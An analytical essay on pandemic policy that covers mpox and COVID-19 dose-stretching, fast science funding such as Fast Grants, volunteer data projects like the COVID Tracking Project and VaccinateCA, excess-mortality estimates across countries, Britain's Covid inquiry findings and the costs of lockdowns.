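In 2022 the FDA itself stretched a scarce vaccine. Mpox, a painful disease related to smallpox, had begun to spread internationally that May, mainly among men who have sex with men. The United States had about 440,000 doses of the best vaccine, Jynneos, but many more people than that wanted it. On 9 August the FDA authorised doctors to inject a fifth of the usual amount into the skin instead of under it. Skin is rich in the cells that start an immune response, so a small dose there can work as well as a larger one injected deeper. In theory, the remaining stock would now provide over two million doses.

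The FDA relied mainly on a trial of 524 adults, published in 2015, in which the smaller dose, given in the skin, produced an antibody response similar to that of the standard dose given under it. Nobody had shown that the smaller dose prevented mpox. The manufacturer, Bavarian Nordic, told the government it had reservations because the safety data were so limited. Clinics often got only three or four doses from a vial, and the injection left a visible mark on some people's forearms. But the smaller dose seems to have worked. In a 2023 study of 309 patients and 608 other people, Alexandra Dalton and colleagues estimated that two doses were about 80 percent effective when given in the skin and 89 percent when given under it, a difference that chance could explain. American cases had already peaked in early August, so the policy's effect on the whole outbreak is uncertain.

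The FDA had about as much evidence in January 2021 for half doses of Moderna's vaccine, which Moderna had compared with full doses in a trial of 600 adults. But manufacturers were about to deliver hundreds of millions of COVID-19 doses, and a regimen with proven efficacy already existed, while little new mpox vaccine was due for months. Still, the FDA's choice in 2022 makes it hard to argue that antibody data could never justify a smaller dose in an emergency.

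### Which reasons for resistance held up

The critics of First Doses First were right that no trial had tested a 12-week gap for Pfizer's vaccine, and the JCVI took a real risk by relying on general principles of immunology. But in comparing an untested schedule with a tested one, the critics left out the people who would get no vaccine at all in January if others got second doses. An unvaccinated 78-year-old was clearly in danger. The lack of data was a reason to monitor people closely and be ready to shorten the gap. A six-week gap would have been no longer than some trial participants had gone between doses. From 21 January the CDC allowed one when clinics could not keep to the schedule, but not as a way of reaching more people. Officials could also have randomly assigned patients to different gaps to test which worked best, but neither Britain nor Canada did this on a large scale.

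Some scientists feared that leaving millions of people partly protected would help the virus evolve resistance to the vaccines. This is plausible, but the virus can mutate in every infection, so a policy that reduces infections also gives it fewer chances to do so. In March 2021, NACI found no evidence either way. Delta arose in India before many people there had received a dose, and scientists first detected Omicron in southern Africa, where few people had received two. No one has traced a major variant to British or Canadian vaccination policy. That does not prove the fear was baseless, but it was a weak reason to leave older people with no protection.

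Predictions of public confusion were mostly wrong. Cancelling appointments caused distress and a great deal of work, as the chief medical officers admitted in their letter, but people came back for their second doses. Canada started far behind the United States but in July 2021 overtook it in the share of people fully vaccinated. Canadians were also less hesitant about vaccines, so the longer gap between doses does not fully explain this. In the yellow fever campaign, uptake was 98 percent, and the WHO found no significant resistance to the smaller dose.

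The legal obstacle was real, but governments could remove it. It helped stop the JCVI from recommending a longer gap in November, and a US clinic that set its own schedule would have broken the terms of the vaccine's emergency use authorisation. The MHRA removed the British obstacle eight days after the JCVI changed its advice, by adding two words to the instructions for Pfizer's vaccine. The FDA could have amended its authorisations in the same way. It chose to wait "until vaccine manufacturers have data and science supporting a change", which left the decision to the companies with the least reason to look for such data.

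## Fast Grants and the volunteers who did work governments had not done

The Nigerian trial of half doses began late partly because few funders would pay for it. Many scientists also had trouble getting funding in the spring of 2020. Laboratories that wanted to study the coronavirus were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on it, and new grants normally took far longer. Private donors funded some of this research. Volunteers took on other neglected jobs, such as counting tests and finding out which pharmacies had vaccine.

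### How Fast Grants worked

The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, conceived Fast Grants during a five-minute call in March 2020, according to Fortune (2023). They launched it in April with Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at Berkeley. *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021), written by the three founders, reports that the application form took scientists less than 30 minutes and that the first grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks.

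Only scientists who led their own research and were already working on COVID-19 could apply. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* puts the grants at $10,000 to $500,000, for work that could help within six months. Winners could spend the money on any COVID-19 research, but had to publish their drafts openly and send a one-paragraph update each month.

Fast Grants raised over $50 million in 2020 and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each. It received more than 6,000 applications, so roughly 1 in 23 succeeded. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, or a combined four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read each winning application, so many of the losing ones must have received only a glance. The founders accepted such quick reviews because they worried more about missing good work than about looking silly.

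The National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an ordinary grant, and 10 to 20 scientists and officials review each successful application. It could move faster in an emergency. In late April 2020, five days after Congress provided the money, it opened a $1.5 billion programme to develop new tests, though it made the first large awards only at the end of July. Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that public funding can also be quick from the start. But in May 2020 Berkeley's press office reported that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many pandemic proposals.

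### What the recipients told their funder

The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded, and 81 replied.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Effect of the grant on the work | 32 percent said it saved a few months; 64 percent said the work would not have happened without it |
| Time spent on grant applications | 57 percent spent more than a quarter of their working time |
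| Effect of being free to spend all their funding as they chose | 78 percent would change their research "a lot"; 81 percent would be more ambitious; 62 percent would work outside their usual field; 44 percent would test more ideas that others think unlikely |
| How well established funders had responded to the pandemic | 5 out of 10 on average |
| How much the pandemic had changed their view of how fast science can move | 9 out of 10 on average |

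This is weak evidence that Fast Grants made a difference. The scientists were judging a funder that had just given them money and might do so again, and if each reply covers one grant, the replies cover fewer than a third of the grants. Few people can say reliably what they would have done without a grant. The founders thought that most recipients might have found the money eventually, and guessed that the grants had made some important work happen about six months sooner. They could have tested this by comparing the output of applicants who narrowly got a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one. The answers about time lost to paperwork are more believable, because scientists know how they spend their weeks.

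### A saliva test from Yale and a drug trial in Brazil

SalivaDirect, a PCR test developed by Anne Wyllie and Nathan Grubaugh at Yale, needed neither swabs nor the kits that other PCR tests used to extract the virus's genetic material, both of which were scarce. Patients spit into any sterile container, and technicians release the genetic material with an enzyme and heat. The FDA authorised the test in August 2020, a month after the application, according to Labcompare's *FDA Issues EUA to Yale-developed, NBA-funded Saliva COVID-19 Test*. Yale let approved laboratories follow its instructions rather than selling them kits. The ingredients came from several suppliers and cost a couple of dollars per test. Grubaugh expected laboratories to charge about $10, according to Health Policy Watch's *Game-changing COVID-19 Saliva Test Receives Regulatory Approval In The United States*.

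More than 200 laboratories had run over 6.5 million SalivaDirect tests by May 2024, according to *Scalable solutions for global health*. That is a good return on a small grant, but American laboratories had already run more than 363 million tests of all kinds by March 2021. Fast Grants was one of several funders. The National Basketball Association and its players' union gave more than $500,000, according to Precision Vaccinations' *NBA and Yale Co-Sponsored Coronavirus Test Scores FDA Authorization*. SalivaDirect might therefore have survived without Fast Grants, although its founders report that Yale's School of Public Health did not fund the test in time.

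Fast Grants also paid for trials of existing drugs, since a drug with a known safety record can reach patients quickly. Few of the American trials took place, because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. The TOGETHER trial, which Fast Grants helped fund, went ahead in Brazil, where Gilmar Reis and colleagues tested several drugs against a placebo in people who had recently fallen ill and were at high risk.

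Their most promising early result was for fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant that may reduce inflammation. *Fluvoxamine for the Early Treatment of COVID-19* reports that 79 of the 741 patients who took it (11 percent) went to hospital or spent more than six hours in an emergency unit, compared with 119 of 756 (16 percent) on the placebo, a 32 percent reduction. Hospital admissions alone were 21 percent lower, with a plausible range from 41 percent fewer to 5 percent more. The FDA declined to authorise the drug in 2022, partly because it doubted that a six-hour stay in an emergency unit was a meaningful measure.

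Later trials of fluvoxamine were less encouraging. Researchers stopped one early because it was unlikely to show a benefit, according to *Overview of the potential use of fluvoxamine for COVID-19 and long COVID*. When *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration* pooled six trials, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. TOGETHER may have helped patients more by ruling drugs out. It found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine or from ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people were taking for COVID-19.

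### The COVID Tracking Project

In early March 2020, American officials could not tell the public how many people had been tested for the virus. The CDC had stopped publishing its count because states had begun testing too and the count no longer covered the whole country. On 4 March Alexis Madrigal and Robinson Meyer, two journalists at The Atlantic, emailed every state to ask. Two days later they reported a national total of fewer than 2,000 people tested, while officials were talking about millions of test kits, according to BloombergQuint's *Data Heroes of Covid Tracking Project Are Still Filling U.S. Government Void*. They founded the COVID Tracking Project with Jeff Hammerbacher, a data scientist who had his own spreadsheet, and Erin Kissane, an editor, and expected it to last a week or two.

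Every afternoon volunteers copied about 800 figures from the websites of states and territories, and other volunteers checked them. Hawaii's lieutenant governor often posted the hospital numbers on Instagram first. Working out what each figure meant was harder than collecting it. Route Fifty's *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021) explains that some states counted tests and others counted people. If 100 people took three tests each and 20 of them tested positive once, a state that counted tests would report that 7 percent were positive, while one that counted people would report 20 percent. Officials were using such percentages to decide whether to reopen schools.

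The CDC's systems tracked flu and other familiar diseases, and reports from doctors took several days to pass through the states. Budget cuts had eliminated more than 50,000 jobs at local health departments, according to 99% Invisible's *Pandemic Tracking and the Future of Data*. Madrigal and Meyer argue in The Atlantic's *Why the Pandemic Experts Failed* (2021) that the government's pandemic plans assumed good data would exist. The CDC also held figures it did not publish, and Madrigal told NPR in *Why A Major COVID-19 Tracking Project Is Shutting Down* (2021) that the Trump administration had suppressed some of them.

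By late spring 2020 the CDC had more than a dozen people copying figures from state websites overnight, much as the volunteers had done since March. The CDC could have started in March too. The White House reproduced one of The COVID Tracking Project's charts, and the project's *Our Analysis* counts more than 1,000 academic papers that cite its data. By November 2020 the project had received $1.42 million in donations and had 30 paid staff and about 300 active volunteers.

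The project stopped collecting data on 7 March 2021, a year after it began, because federal figures had become good enough. By then, nearly every hospital was reporting to the health department. Local figures took longer, and the New York Times kept its own count from more than 100 state and local sources until March 2023, according to FlowingData's *NYT switches to CDC data for their Covid dashboard* (2023).

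In the first weeks, the main problem was the lack of working tests, and an accurate count would mostly have shown how few people had been tested. Madrigal and Meyer therefore go too far when they call the lack of data the fault on which "the entire catastrophe pivots". Publishing the number of people tested was still useful, because it contradicted official assurances.

### VaccinateCA

California reported in mid-January 2021 that it had used only 27 percent of the vaccine doses it had received. Some of the remaining doses were in pharmacies while people who wanted them could not find them. Iowa Public Radio (2021) described one man who asked his doctor and his pharmacist, then found that the state's health website had no list of vaccination sites and no help desk.

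On 14 January Patrick McKenzie, an American software engineer in Tokyo, suggested on Twitter that someone build such a list. By the next morning, about 70 volunteers had gathered online. That day they made about 125 calls to pharmacies and other providers, found 24 places with vaccine and listed them on a website. McKenzie became chief executive of the project, VaccinateCA, and recounts it in *The story of VaccinateCA* (Works in Progress, 2022).

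Officials did not know where the doses were because the supply passed through so many organizations. The federal government allocated vaccine to states, which passed it to counties, which passed it to clinics. From February, about half the national supply went directly to pharmacy chains instead. A hospital group might receive a shipment at one address and distribute it among a dozen sites, but the state's records would show only the original address. California paid for an appointment website, My Turn, but several counties had bought their own systems and would not use it. Some pharmacy chains had also made the federal government promise not to publish their stock.

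Pharmacists knew whether they had vaccine and would tell anyone who phoned. California has about 6,000 pharmacies, and a caller can reach about 100 a day, so 60 people could check every pharmacy daily, or 20 people could do it every three days. Any state could have hired a call centre to do this. One official the volunteers consulted worried that a wrong entry would send frail people on a wasted journey, and that a website would not help people without smartphones. These were good reasons to check the data carefully and offer a telephone line, but people were already making dozens of fruitless calls.

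The callers sometimes found mistakes that nobody else was looking for. In San Bernardino County, 13 Rite Aid branches had vaccine but no appointments, because the county's booking site did not list those branches. A volunteer who knew the site mentioned this to a pharmacist, who immediately called the county. McKenzie estimated that the correction made more than 500 doses available.

On 2 March Google began showing VaccinateCA's data in its searches and maps. Google had previously had reliable information on 127 Californian sites, and VaccinateCA supplied about 5,000. By late May the project was tracking 75,000 places across the country. It cost about $1.2 million, half for staff and half for call centres. My Turn cost more than $50 million in 2021, though it also booked appointments. VaccinateCA let its staff go at the end of June, after donors redirected money they had promised, and in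 August it sent visitors to the federal site, Vaccines.gov.

McKenzie believes the effort probably saved a few thousand lives, according to Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. His rule of thumb is that every 10,000 "dose-days" save one life, a dose-day being one person vaccinated one day sooner. This looks too generous. In January 2021 about 3,000 Americans were dying each day, about 2,400 of them aged 65 or over. Among 55 million older people, that is one death for every 23,000 person-days, and the rate had fallen by March. An earlier appointment also saves no lives overall if someone else would have used the dose that day. If the project brought vaccination forward by 10 million dose-days, it saved at most about 400 lives at January's death rate. Even if it saved only 40, it would have cost just $30,000 per life.

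### What the gaps say about the agencies and about society

Both volunteer projects did work that the government knew how to do and could easily afford. No law stopped the CDC from copying numbers off state websites in March, or California from calling pharmacies in December. Their inaction was a clearer failure than many of the decisions about vaccines, because acting carried so little risk.

A more hopeful reading is that a society includes its magazines, charities and software engineers as well as its agencies. If an amateur group can correct an official failure within days and the government then uses its work, the society is more adequate than the agency was. Such corrections depend on freedoms that many countries lack. When VaccinateCA considered expanding abroad, contacts in one country warned that a local team would be arrested and beaten if it embarrassed the government.

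But this help depended on luck. VaccinateCA began a month after the first American vaccinations, because one person with many followers happened to get frustrated. Volunteers in other states struggled to make hundreds of calls a day without paid staff. Nobody knows how many similar gaps went unfilled, because histories cover only the successful projects. Private funders could also be as cautious as public ones. McKenzie spent about half his time raising money, and one funder put the project through a long application, then declined to fund it because it would not create a lasting institution. Few organisations gave to Fast Grants, whose donors were mostly individuals.

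Private money was also small beside public spending. The $50 million that Fast Grants raised would have covered about ten hours of the NIH's annual budget of about $42 billion. The founders acknowledge that they did not change the vaccine timetable, and they praise Operation Warp Speed and the NIH's earlier support for the research behind the vaccines. Donors could not speed up ethics boards, and volunteers could not order hospitals to report their patients or companies to make more doses. They did best when the need was for information or a modest sum of money that someone could give without asking permission.

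### Private promotion of unproven treatments

Private individuals also spread bad advice. On 16 March 2020 Elon Musk said on Twitter that chloroquine, a malaria drug closely related to hydroxychloroquine, might be worth considering, and linked to a document by two enthusiasts. Within days President Trump was praising both drugs. Musk was also a donor to Fast Grants, according to Marginal Revolution's *In Praise of Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison* (2021).

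Ivermectin had more organised support. A private group of doctors promoted it, and one of them told a Senate committee in December 2020 that it was almost miraculous. By August 2021 American pharmacies were filling about 88,000 prescriptions a week, up from 3,600 before the pandemic. Steve Kirsch, a technology entrepreneur, set up a fund that helped pay for early research on fluvoxamine, which was a reasonable bet. In 2021 he began claiming that COVID-19 vaccines were killing large numbers of people, and the fund's scientific advisers resigned. Donors who can act without a committee can also make serious mistakes. Fast Grants limited this risk by paying for research, including placebo-controlled trials that could show that the treatments it hoped would work did not.

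### What became of the model

Fast Grants has influenced other funders of science. In 2021 Collison and Hsu helped found the $650 million Arc Institute, which supports its scientists for eight years at a time without making them apply for each project. *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (Lang, 2024) reports that the Experiment Foundation made about 250 small grants in three years. Some scientists dislike the trend, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). One risk is that hurried reviewers will favour famous names. Fast Grants did not score applicants on their university, yet a large share of its money went to the top twenty institutions. The founders were surprised that scientists at those institutions needed the money.

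Some funders of AI safety research have also tried to move quickly. Manifund, a website that channels donations to projects including AI safety research, was modelled partly on Fast Grants. Lightspeed Grants told applicants within two weeks whether they would get a small early grant, but a shortage of money made it hard to run again. The FTX Future Fund let selected people make grants on their own judgement, and closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. Applicants to other funders in the field have commonly reported waiting three to six months for an answer.

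## How countries compared, by deaths and by costs

Only governments could close borders and schools or order people to stay at home, and they used these powers very differently. Death rates varied enormously between countries. Comparing them fairly requires a count of deaths that does not depend on how much each country tested.

### How researchers estimate excess deaths

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries. Many people die of the virus undiagnosed where tests are scarce, and countries have different rules for recording it as the cause of death. On 31 May 2021 Peru's government raised its official toll from 69,342 to 180,764 after reviewing its death records.

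Excess mortality avoids most of these problems because it starts from a count of deaths from all causes. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky et al., 2022) also gives it as a P-score, the excess as a percentage of expected deaths. If a country expected 100 deaths and had 140, its P-score is 40 percent. This helps when comparing old and young populations. Germany and Iran each had about 83 million people in 2019, but almost 2.5 times as many died in Germany that year, mainly because Germans are older. An extra 100,000 deaths would be the same per head in both countries but a much larger percentage increase in Iran.

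Excess mortality includes people who died because hospitals were too full to treat them, and it subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, for instance because precautions also stopped flu. Its weakness is that nobody can observe the baseline, the number of deaths expected without the pandemic. Suppose deaths in an ageing country rise by 2,000 a year, from 100,000 in 2015 to 108,000 in 2019, and then reach 114,000 in 2020. Using the average of the five earlier years as the baseline gives 104,000 expected deaths and an excess of 10,000. Continuing the trend gives 110,000 expected deaths and an excess of 4,000.

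Estimates of excess deaths can change a lot with the data and method used. The WHO team first put Germany's excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 at 195,000. An adjustment to earlier death counts had created a false dip in 2019, and the team's flexible trend line followed the dip downwards, which made the number of expected deaths too low. With the raw counts and a straight line, the excess fell to 122,000. The same correction raised Sweden's from 11,300 to 13,400. In *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic*, Nepomuceno, Klimkin and colleagues (2022) tried several methods on 26 countries and found that the choice of method changed the countries' ranking.

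### The global toll

Countries reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021. For the same years, Msemburi and colleagues estimated 14.8 million excess deaths (range 13.2 to 16.6 million), which is the WHO's figure. Wang, Paulson and colleagues (2022) estimated 18.2 million (range 17.1 to 19.6 million) in *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a *Lancet* study led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. The two ranges do not overlap, so at least one team was too confident. The institute's later study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, gives about 15.9 million, much closer to the WHO's figure. The Economist's running estimate for the whole pandemic had a range of 18.2 to 33.5 million by November 2023.

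WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) gives the newest official figure of 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths. By 2023 there were about nine further excess deaths for every reported COVID-19 death, largely because countries had cut back on testing.

Much of the uncertainty comes from missing records. Only 100 countries had monthly national death counts for the WHO team to use, including only 6 of the 47 in its Africa region. For many of the others, the team predicted deaths from data such as reported COVID-19 deaths, the share of tests that were positive, and the strictness of restrictions. India accounts for 4.7 million of the WHO's estimated total of 14.8 million. The estimate for India is based on records from 17 of its 36 states and territories, and the true number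 could plausibly be between 3.3 and 6.5 million.

The COVID-19 pandemic killed a much smaller share of the world's population than the 1918 flu pandemic. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that excess deaths came to 0.06 percent of the population in 2020 and 0.13 percent in 2021, compared with about 1 percent in the 1918 pandemic.

### Seven countries in 2020 and 2021

The death rates below come from the WHO's estimates, except for the rate for Taiwan, which is not a WHO member. Taiwan's rate comes from the IHME's later study. The preparedness index is the Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019. Output means gross domestic product.

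| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, 2020–21 | Rank in the 2019 preparedness index | Change in output, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 437 | 49 | −11 percent |
| United States | 140 | 1 | −2 percent |
| United Kingdom | 109 | 2 | −10 percent |
| Sweden | 65 | 7 | −2 percent |
| South Korea | 6 | 9 | −1 percent |
| New Zealand | Below zero | 35 | −1 percent |
| Taiwan | Below zero | Not included | +3 percent |

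Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and never needed a national lockdown. South Korea relied on early testing and contact tracing. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and locked down on 25 March, before anyone there had died of the virus. Geography helped all three, since New Zealand and Taiwan are islands and South Korea's only land border is sealed, but Britain, which is also mostly an island, had a similar advantage.

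Peru acted early as well. It ordered people to stay at home on 16 March 2020, a week before Britain did and before Peru had confirmed its first death, yet about twice as many Peruvians died over the two years as the WHO had expected. Most Peruvian workers had informal jobs and could not live long without their daily earnings, so many could not afford to obey the order. Fewer than half of households had a refrigerator, so people kept going to crowded markets. Hospitals also ran short of oxygen.

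The gap narrowed after 2021, when the Omicron variant reached the countries that had kept the virus out. Taiwan had reported 850 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021 and about 15,000 a year later. In South Korea, deaths from all causes rose by 17 percent in 2022. New Zealand still had fewer deaths than projected over the three years to 2022, according to *Covid-19 related excess mortality*. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* places Australia, which had also closed its borders, among the countries with the lowest excess mortality. Yet by the end of 2024, Australia's excess deaths had reached 2,813 per 100,000 people aged 85 and over, compared with 31 per 100,000 people aged 15 to 64.

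These countries prevented deaths rather than just postponing them, because most of their people first caught the virus after being vaccinated, when it was much less likely to kill them. Taiwan's 15,000 deaths come to about 65 per 100,000 people, roughly a fifth of the rate the United States had reported by May 2023.

### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden is the most disputed case, because it never ordered people to stay at home and it kept schools open for most children under 16. In 2020 it had by far the highest excess mortality in the Nordic region, with 8 percent more deaths than expected, as *Cause-specific excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway, and Sweden* reports. Its neighbours had their worst year in 2022, when deaths in Denmark, Finland and Norway were 9 to 14 percent above the expected number. (A different baseline reduces Denmark's figure to 5 percent.)

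Whether Sweden or Norway had more excess deaths from 2020 to 2022 depends on the baseline. *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* finds that deaths were 4.4 percent above the 2017 to 2019 average in Sweden and 5.0 percent above it in Norway. *The Swedish COVID-19 approach* finds more excess deaths in Sweden, with 158 per 100,000 people against Norway's 129. *The aftermath of COVID-19* uses a 2015 to 2019 baseline and finds about the same excess mortality in Sweden, Norway and Denmark, and twice as much in Finland. Sweden did well compared with Europe as a whole, where the median country had 351 excess deaths per 100,000.

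A three-year total does not show when people died. About 60 percent of Sweden's excess deaths came in 2020, and none of Norway's did. If Sweden's excess deaths had followed Norway's timing, about 7,000 of the people who died in 2020 would have survived that year, and most of them could have had a vaccine within months. Some of the people who died later in Norway were probably frail people whom its precautions had protected from other infections. In 2020 and 2021, Norwegian deaths from other respiratory diseases fell by more than the number of COVID-19 deaths. So Sweden's good three-year total does not show that restrictions in 2020 were pointless, though it does refute the predictions of lasting catastrophe that many people made about Sweden that spring.

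### Preparedness scores and trust

The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It ranked the United States and Britain first and second, although its main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared. Most early attempts to check its scores against the course of the pandemic found that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

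*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the relationship between preparedness scores and reported death rates in major European Union countries and Britain changed over time. The correlation coefficient is 1 if two measures rise together perfectly and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Early in the pandemic it was 0.52, so countries that looked better prepared tended to have higher death rates. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 the coefficient was −0.55, so the countries that looked better prepared tended to have lower death rates. Busy, well-connected countries may have caught the virus first, and rich countries got vaccines first.

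In February 2022 Thomas Bollyky, Erin Hulland and colleagues published a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or death rates, but countries where people had more trust in their government and one another had fewer infections. Using a model, they estimated that there would have been 40 percent fewer infections worldwide if every country had matched Denmark's level of trust in other people, and 13 percent fewer if every country had matched its trust in government. A plausible reason is that people who trust others expect them to follow the rules, and so follow the rules themselves.

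These figures show a correlation, and a government that handles crises well may earn trust as a result. Trust alone was also not enough, since Sweden and Norway are both high-trust countries but had very different results in 2020.

The index matched death rates better once researchers corrected for two distortions. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of the virus, and *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that these countries also count their deaths more fully. A poor country with a young population and few tests can therefore appear to have done well. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths in place of reported ones, adjusted for age, and found that countries with higher scores had lower death rates on average. Several of the researchers had helped create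 the index, so they had an interest in this result, but both corrections are sound. The United States remained a clear exception, because it had the laboratories and expertise that earn a high score but failed to use them in time.

### Britain's lost month

Britain had planned mainly for a flu pandemic, and in its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency. In its second report, the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". All four British governments failed to treat the virus as urgent, even though they knew it could infect up to 80 percent of the population in a reasonable worst case and it had become clear that the testing system could not cope. The government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

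Delay mattered because infections were doubling every three or four days, so waiting a week meant about four times as many infections when the measures began. The inquiry said in its summary that modelling had "established" that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The figure comes from a paper by Edward Knock and colleagues, who estimated that the earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their range for the 25,600 estimate was 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

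In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* criticised the inquiry's summary for overstating how certain the modelling result was and for misdescribing the scenario. Neil Ferguson, who gave the evidence, confirmed that in the scenario both the voluntary advice of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown came a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary conceded that the word "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many thousands of lives.

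The figure of 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the deaths caused by starting Britain's whole response a week late, not of the lives saved by compulsion compared with advice. This fits the inquiry's conclusion that Britain might have needed a shorter lockdown, or conceivably none, if the advice of 16 March had come sooner.

The autumn of 2020 is a clearer failure than the spring. By then governments had better data and far more tests, and scientists had predicted a second wave. On 21 September the British government's scientific advisers put a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown at the top of their list of options, but ministers did not impose one in England. The inquiry called the repeated mistakes "inexcusable". Scotland acted quickly against local outbreaks that autumn, and cases grew more slowly there than in the rest of the UK. Wales imposed its circuit breaker too late and had the highest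 age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December.

### Protective equipment and care homes

Britain also wasted most of the money it spent on protective equipment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) reports that the four governments spent £42.3 billion on protective equipment, ventilators and tests by June 2022. Protective equipment accounted for £14.9 billion of this, of which £9.9 billion was wasted, according to STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds*. The waste was almost twice what the Treasury approved for vaccines in July 2020.

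The need to buy quickly justified some waste. Hospitals needed gowns and masks, every country was bidding for them, and running out would have been worse than buying too many. But the inquiry attributes much of the loss to poor preparation. Buyers could not easily see how much equipment hospitals had or how fast hospitals were using it, and some of what they bought was unsafe. Officials also set up a High Priority Lane, which tended to favour suppliers with connections to the government. The inquiry blames this on a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions.

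The inquiry's report on social care followed on 20 October 2026. More than 43,000 people died with COVID-19 in British care homes between March 2020 and July 2022. In March 2020 all four governments discharged hospital patients faster to free up beds. Hits Radio reports that Hallett did not criticise this decision, but found that a shortage of tests meant many patients entered care homes without knowing whether they were infected. That March, official guidance in England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not tell homes to isolate the new arrivals. Isolation would have been the obvious precaution when tests were short, and it required no new technology.

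Care home staff were advised to stay two metres away from residents they had to wash and feed. Some wore bin bags or festival ponchos for lack of proper equipment. Ministers claimed to have put a "protective ring" around care homes, but the Covid Inquiry found no such protection before mid-April. It concluded that social care "appeared to be something of an afterthought" while governments concentrated on hospitals (quoted in Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*). Later protections were badly designed, and homes restricted visits so severely that many residents' health declined.

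### The costs of restrictions

The countries with the fewest deaths did not generally have deeper recessions. Output grew in Taiwan in 2020 and barely fell in South Korea, while Peru and Britain had many deaths and severe recessions. Britain's fall looks larger than some others because its statisticians measure public services partly by the number of lessons and operations delivered. Sweden's economy shrank about as much as Denmark's.

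One reason is that frightened people stay at home without an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to compare American businesses on either side of local boundaries where the rules differed. Visits to businesses fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. This suggests that lifting the orders would have done little for the economy, and that the orders prevented fewer infections than their supporters assumed, at least where people were already alarmed.

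School closures were different, because parents could not send their children to a closed school. At their peak in April 2020, closures affected about 1.6 billion students. In 2023, Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues reviewed 42 studies from 15 countries and found that children had lost about 35 percent of a normal year's learning, with larger losses among poor children. Swedish primary pupils showed no loss in reading. Uganda kept most of its schools fully or partly closed for nearly two years, although its population is among the youngest in the world and was therefore at relatively low risk.

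Lost liberty is harder to measure. New Zealand required returning citizens to stay in quarantine hotels, and from September 2021 it allocated the rooms by a virtual lottery. Citizens who kept losing could not go home, some of them while a relative was dying. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the system had unjustifiably limited their right to return. New Zealand's response was among the best in the world by excess deaths, but some of its citizens abroad had good reason to judge it less favorably.

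The PRIME Commission, a project of the National University of Singapore and *The Lancet*, published 20 country studies in September 2026 on the people whom pandemic policies had failed to protect. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that limits on movement left millions without income in countries such as Ethiopia, Indonesia and Lebanon, and that some households went hungry within days. In Peru, emergency payments did not cover domestic workers. Indonesians without a national identity number could not get vaccinated.

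The commission mainly argues against restrictions without support. Someone who lives in a crowded flat and is paid by the day can isolate only if the state provides food, cash and perhaps a room. The commission found that countries with universal health care, social protection and trusted institutions did better, and named New Zealand, South Korea, Finland and Bhutan as examples. Yet despite these protections, Finland had the highest excess mortality of the four large Nordic countries between 2020 and 2022.

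### *In Covid's Wake* and its critics

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, political scientists at Princeton, argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that governments imposed these costs without weighing them properly. They point out that expert reviews before the pandemic, including one by the WHO in 2019, had found only weak evidence that many of the same measures worked against flu. They also accuse officials of suppressing debate. In October 2020 three scientists proposed in the Great Barrington Declaration that society protect the vulnerable and let everyone else resume normal life. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, dismissed them in a private email as "fringe epidemiologists" and called for a quick published rebuttal.

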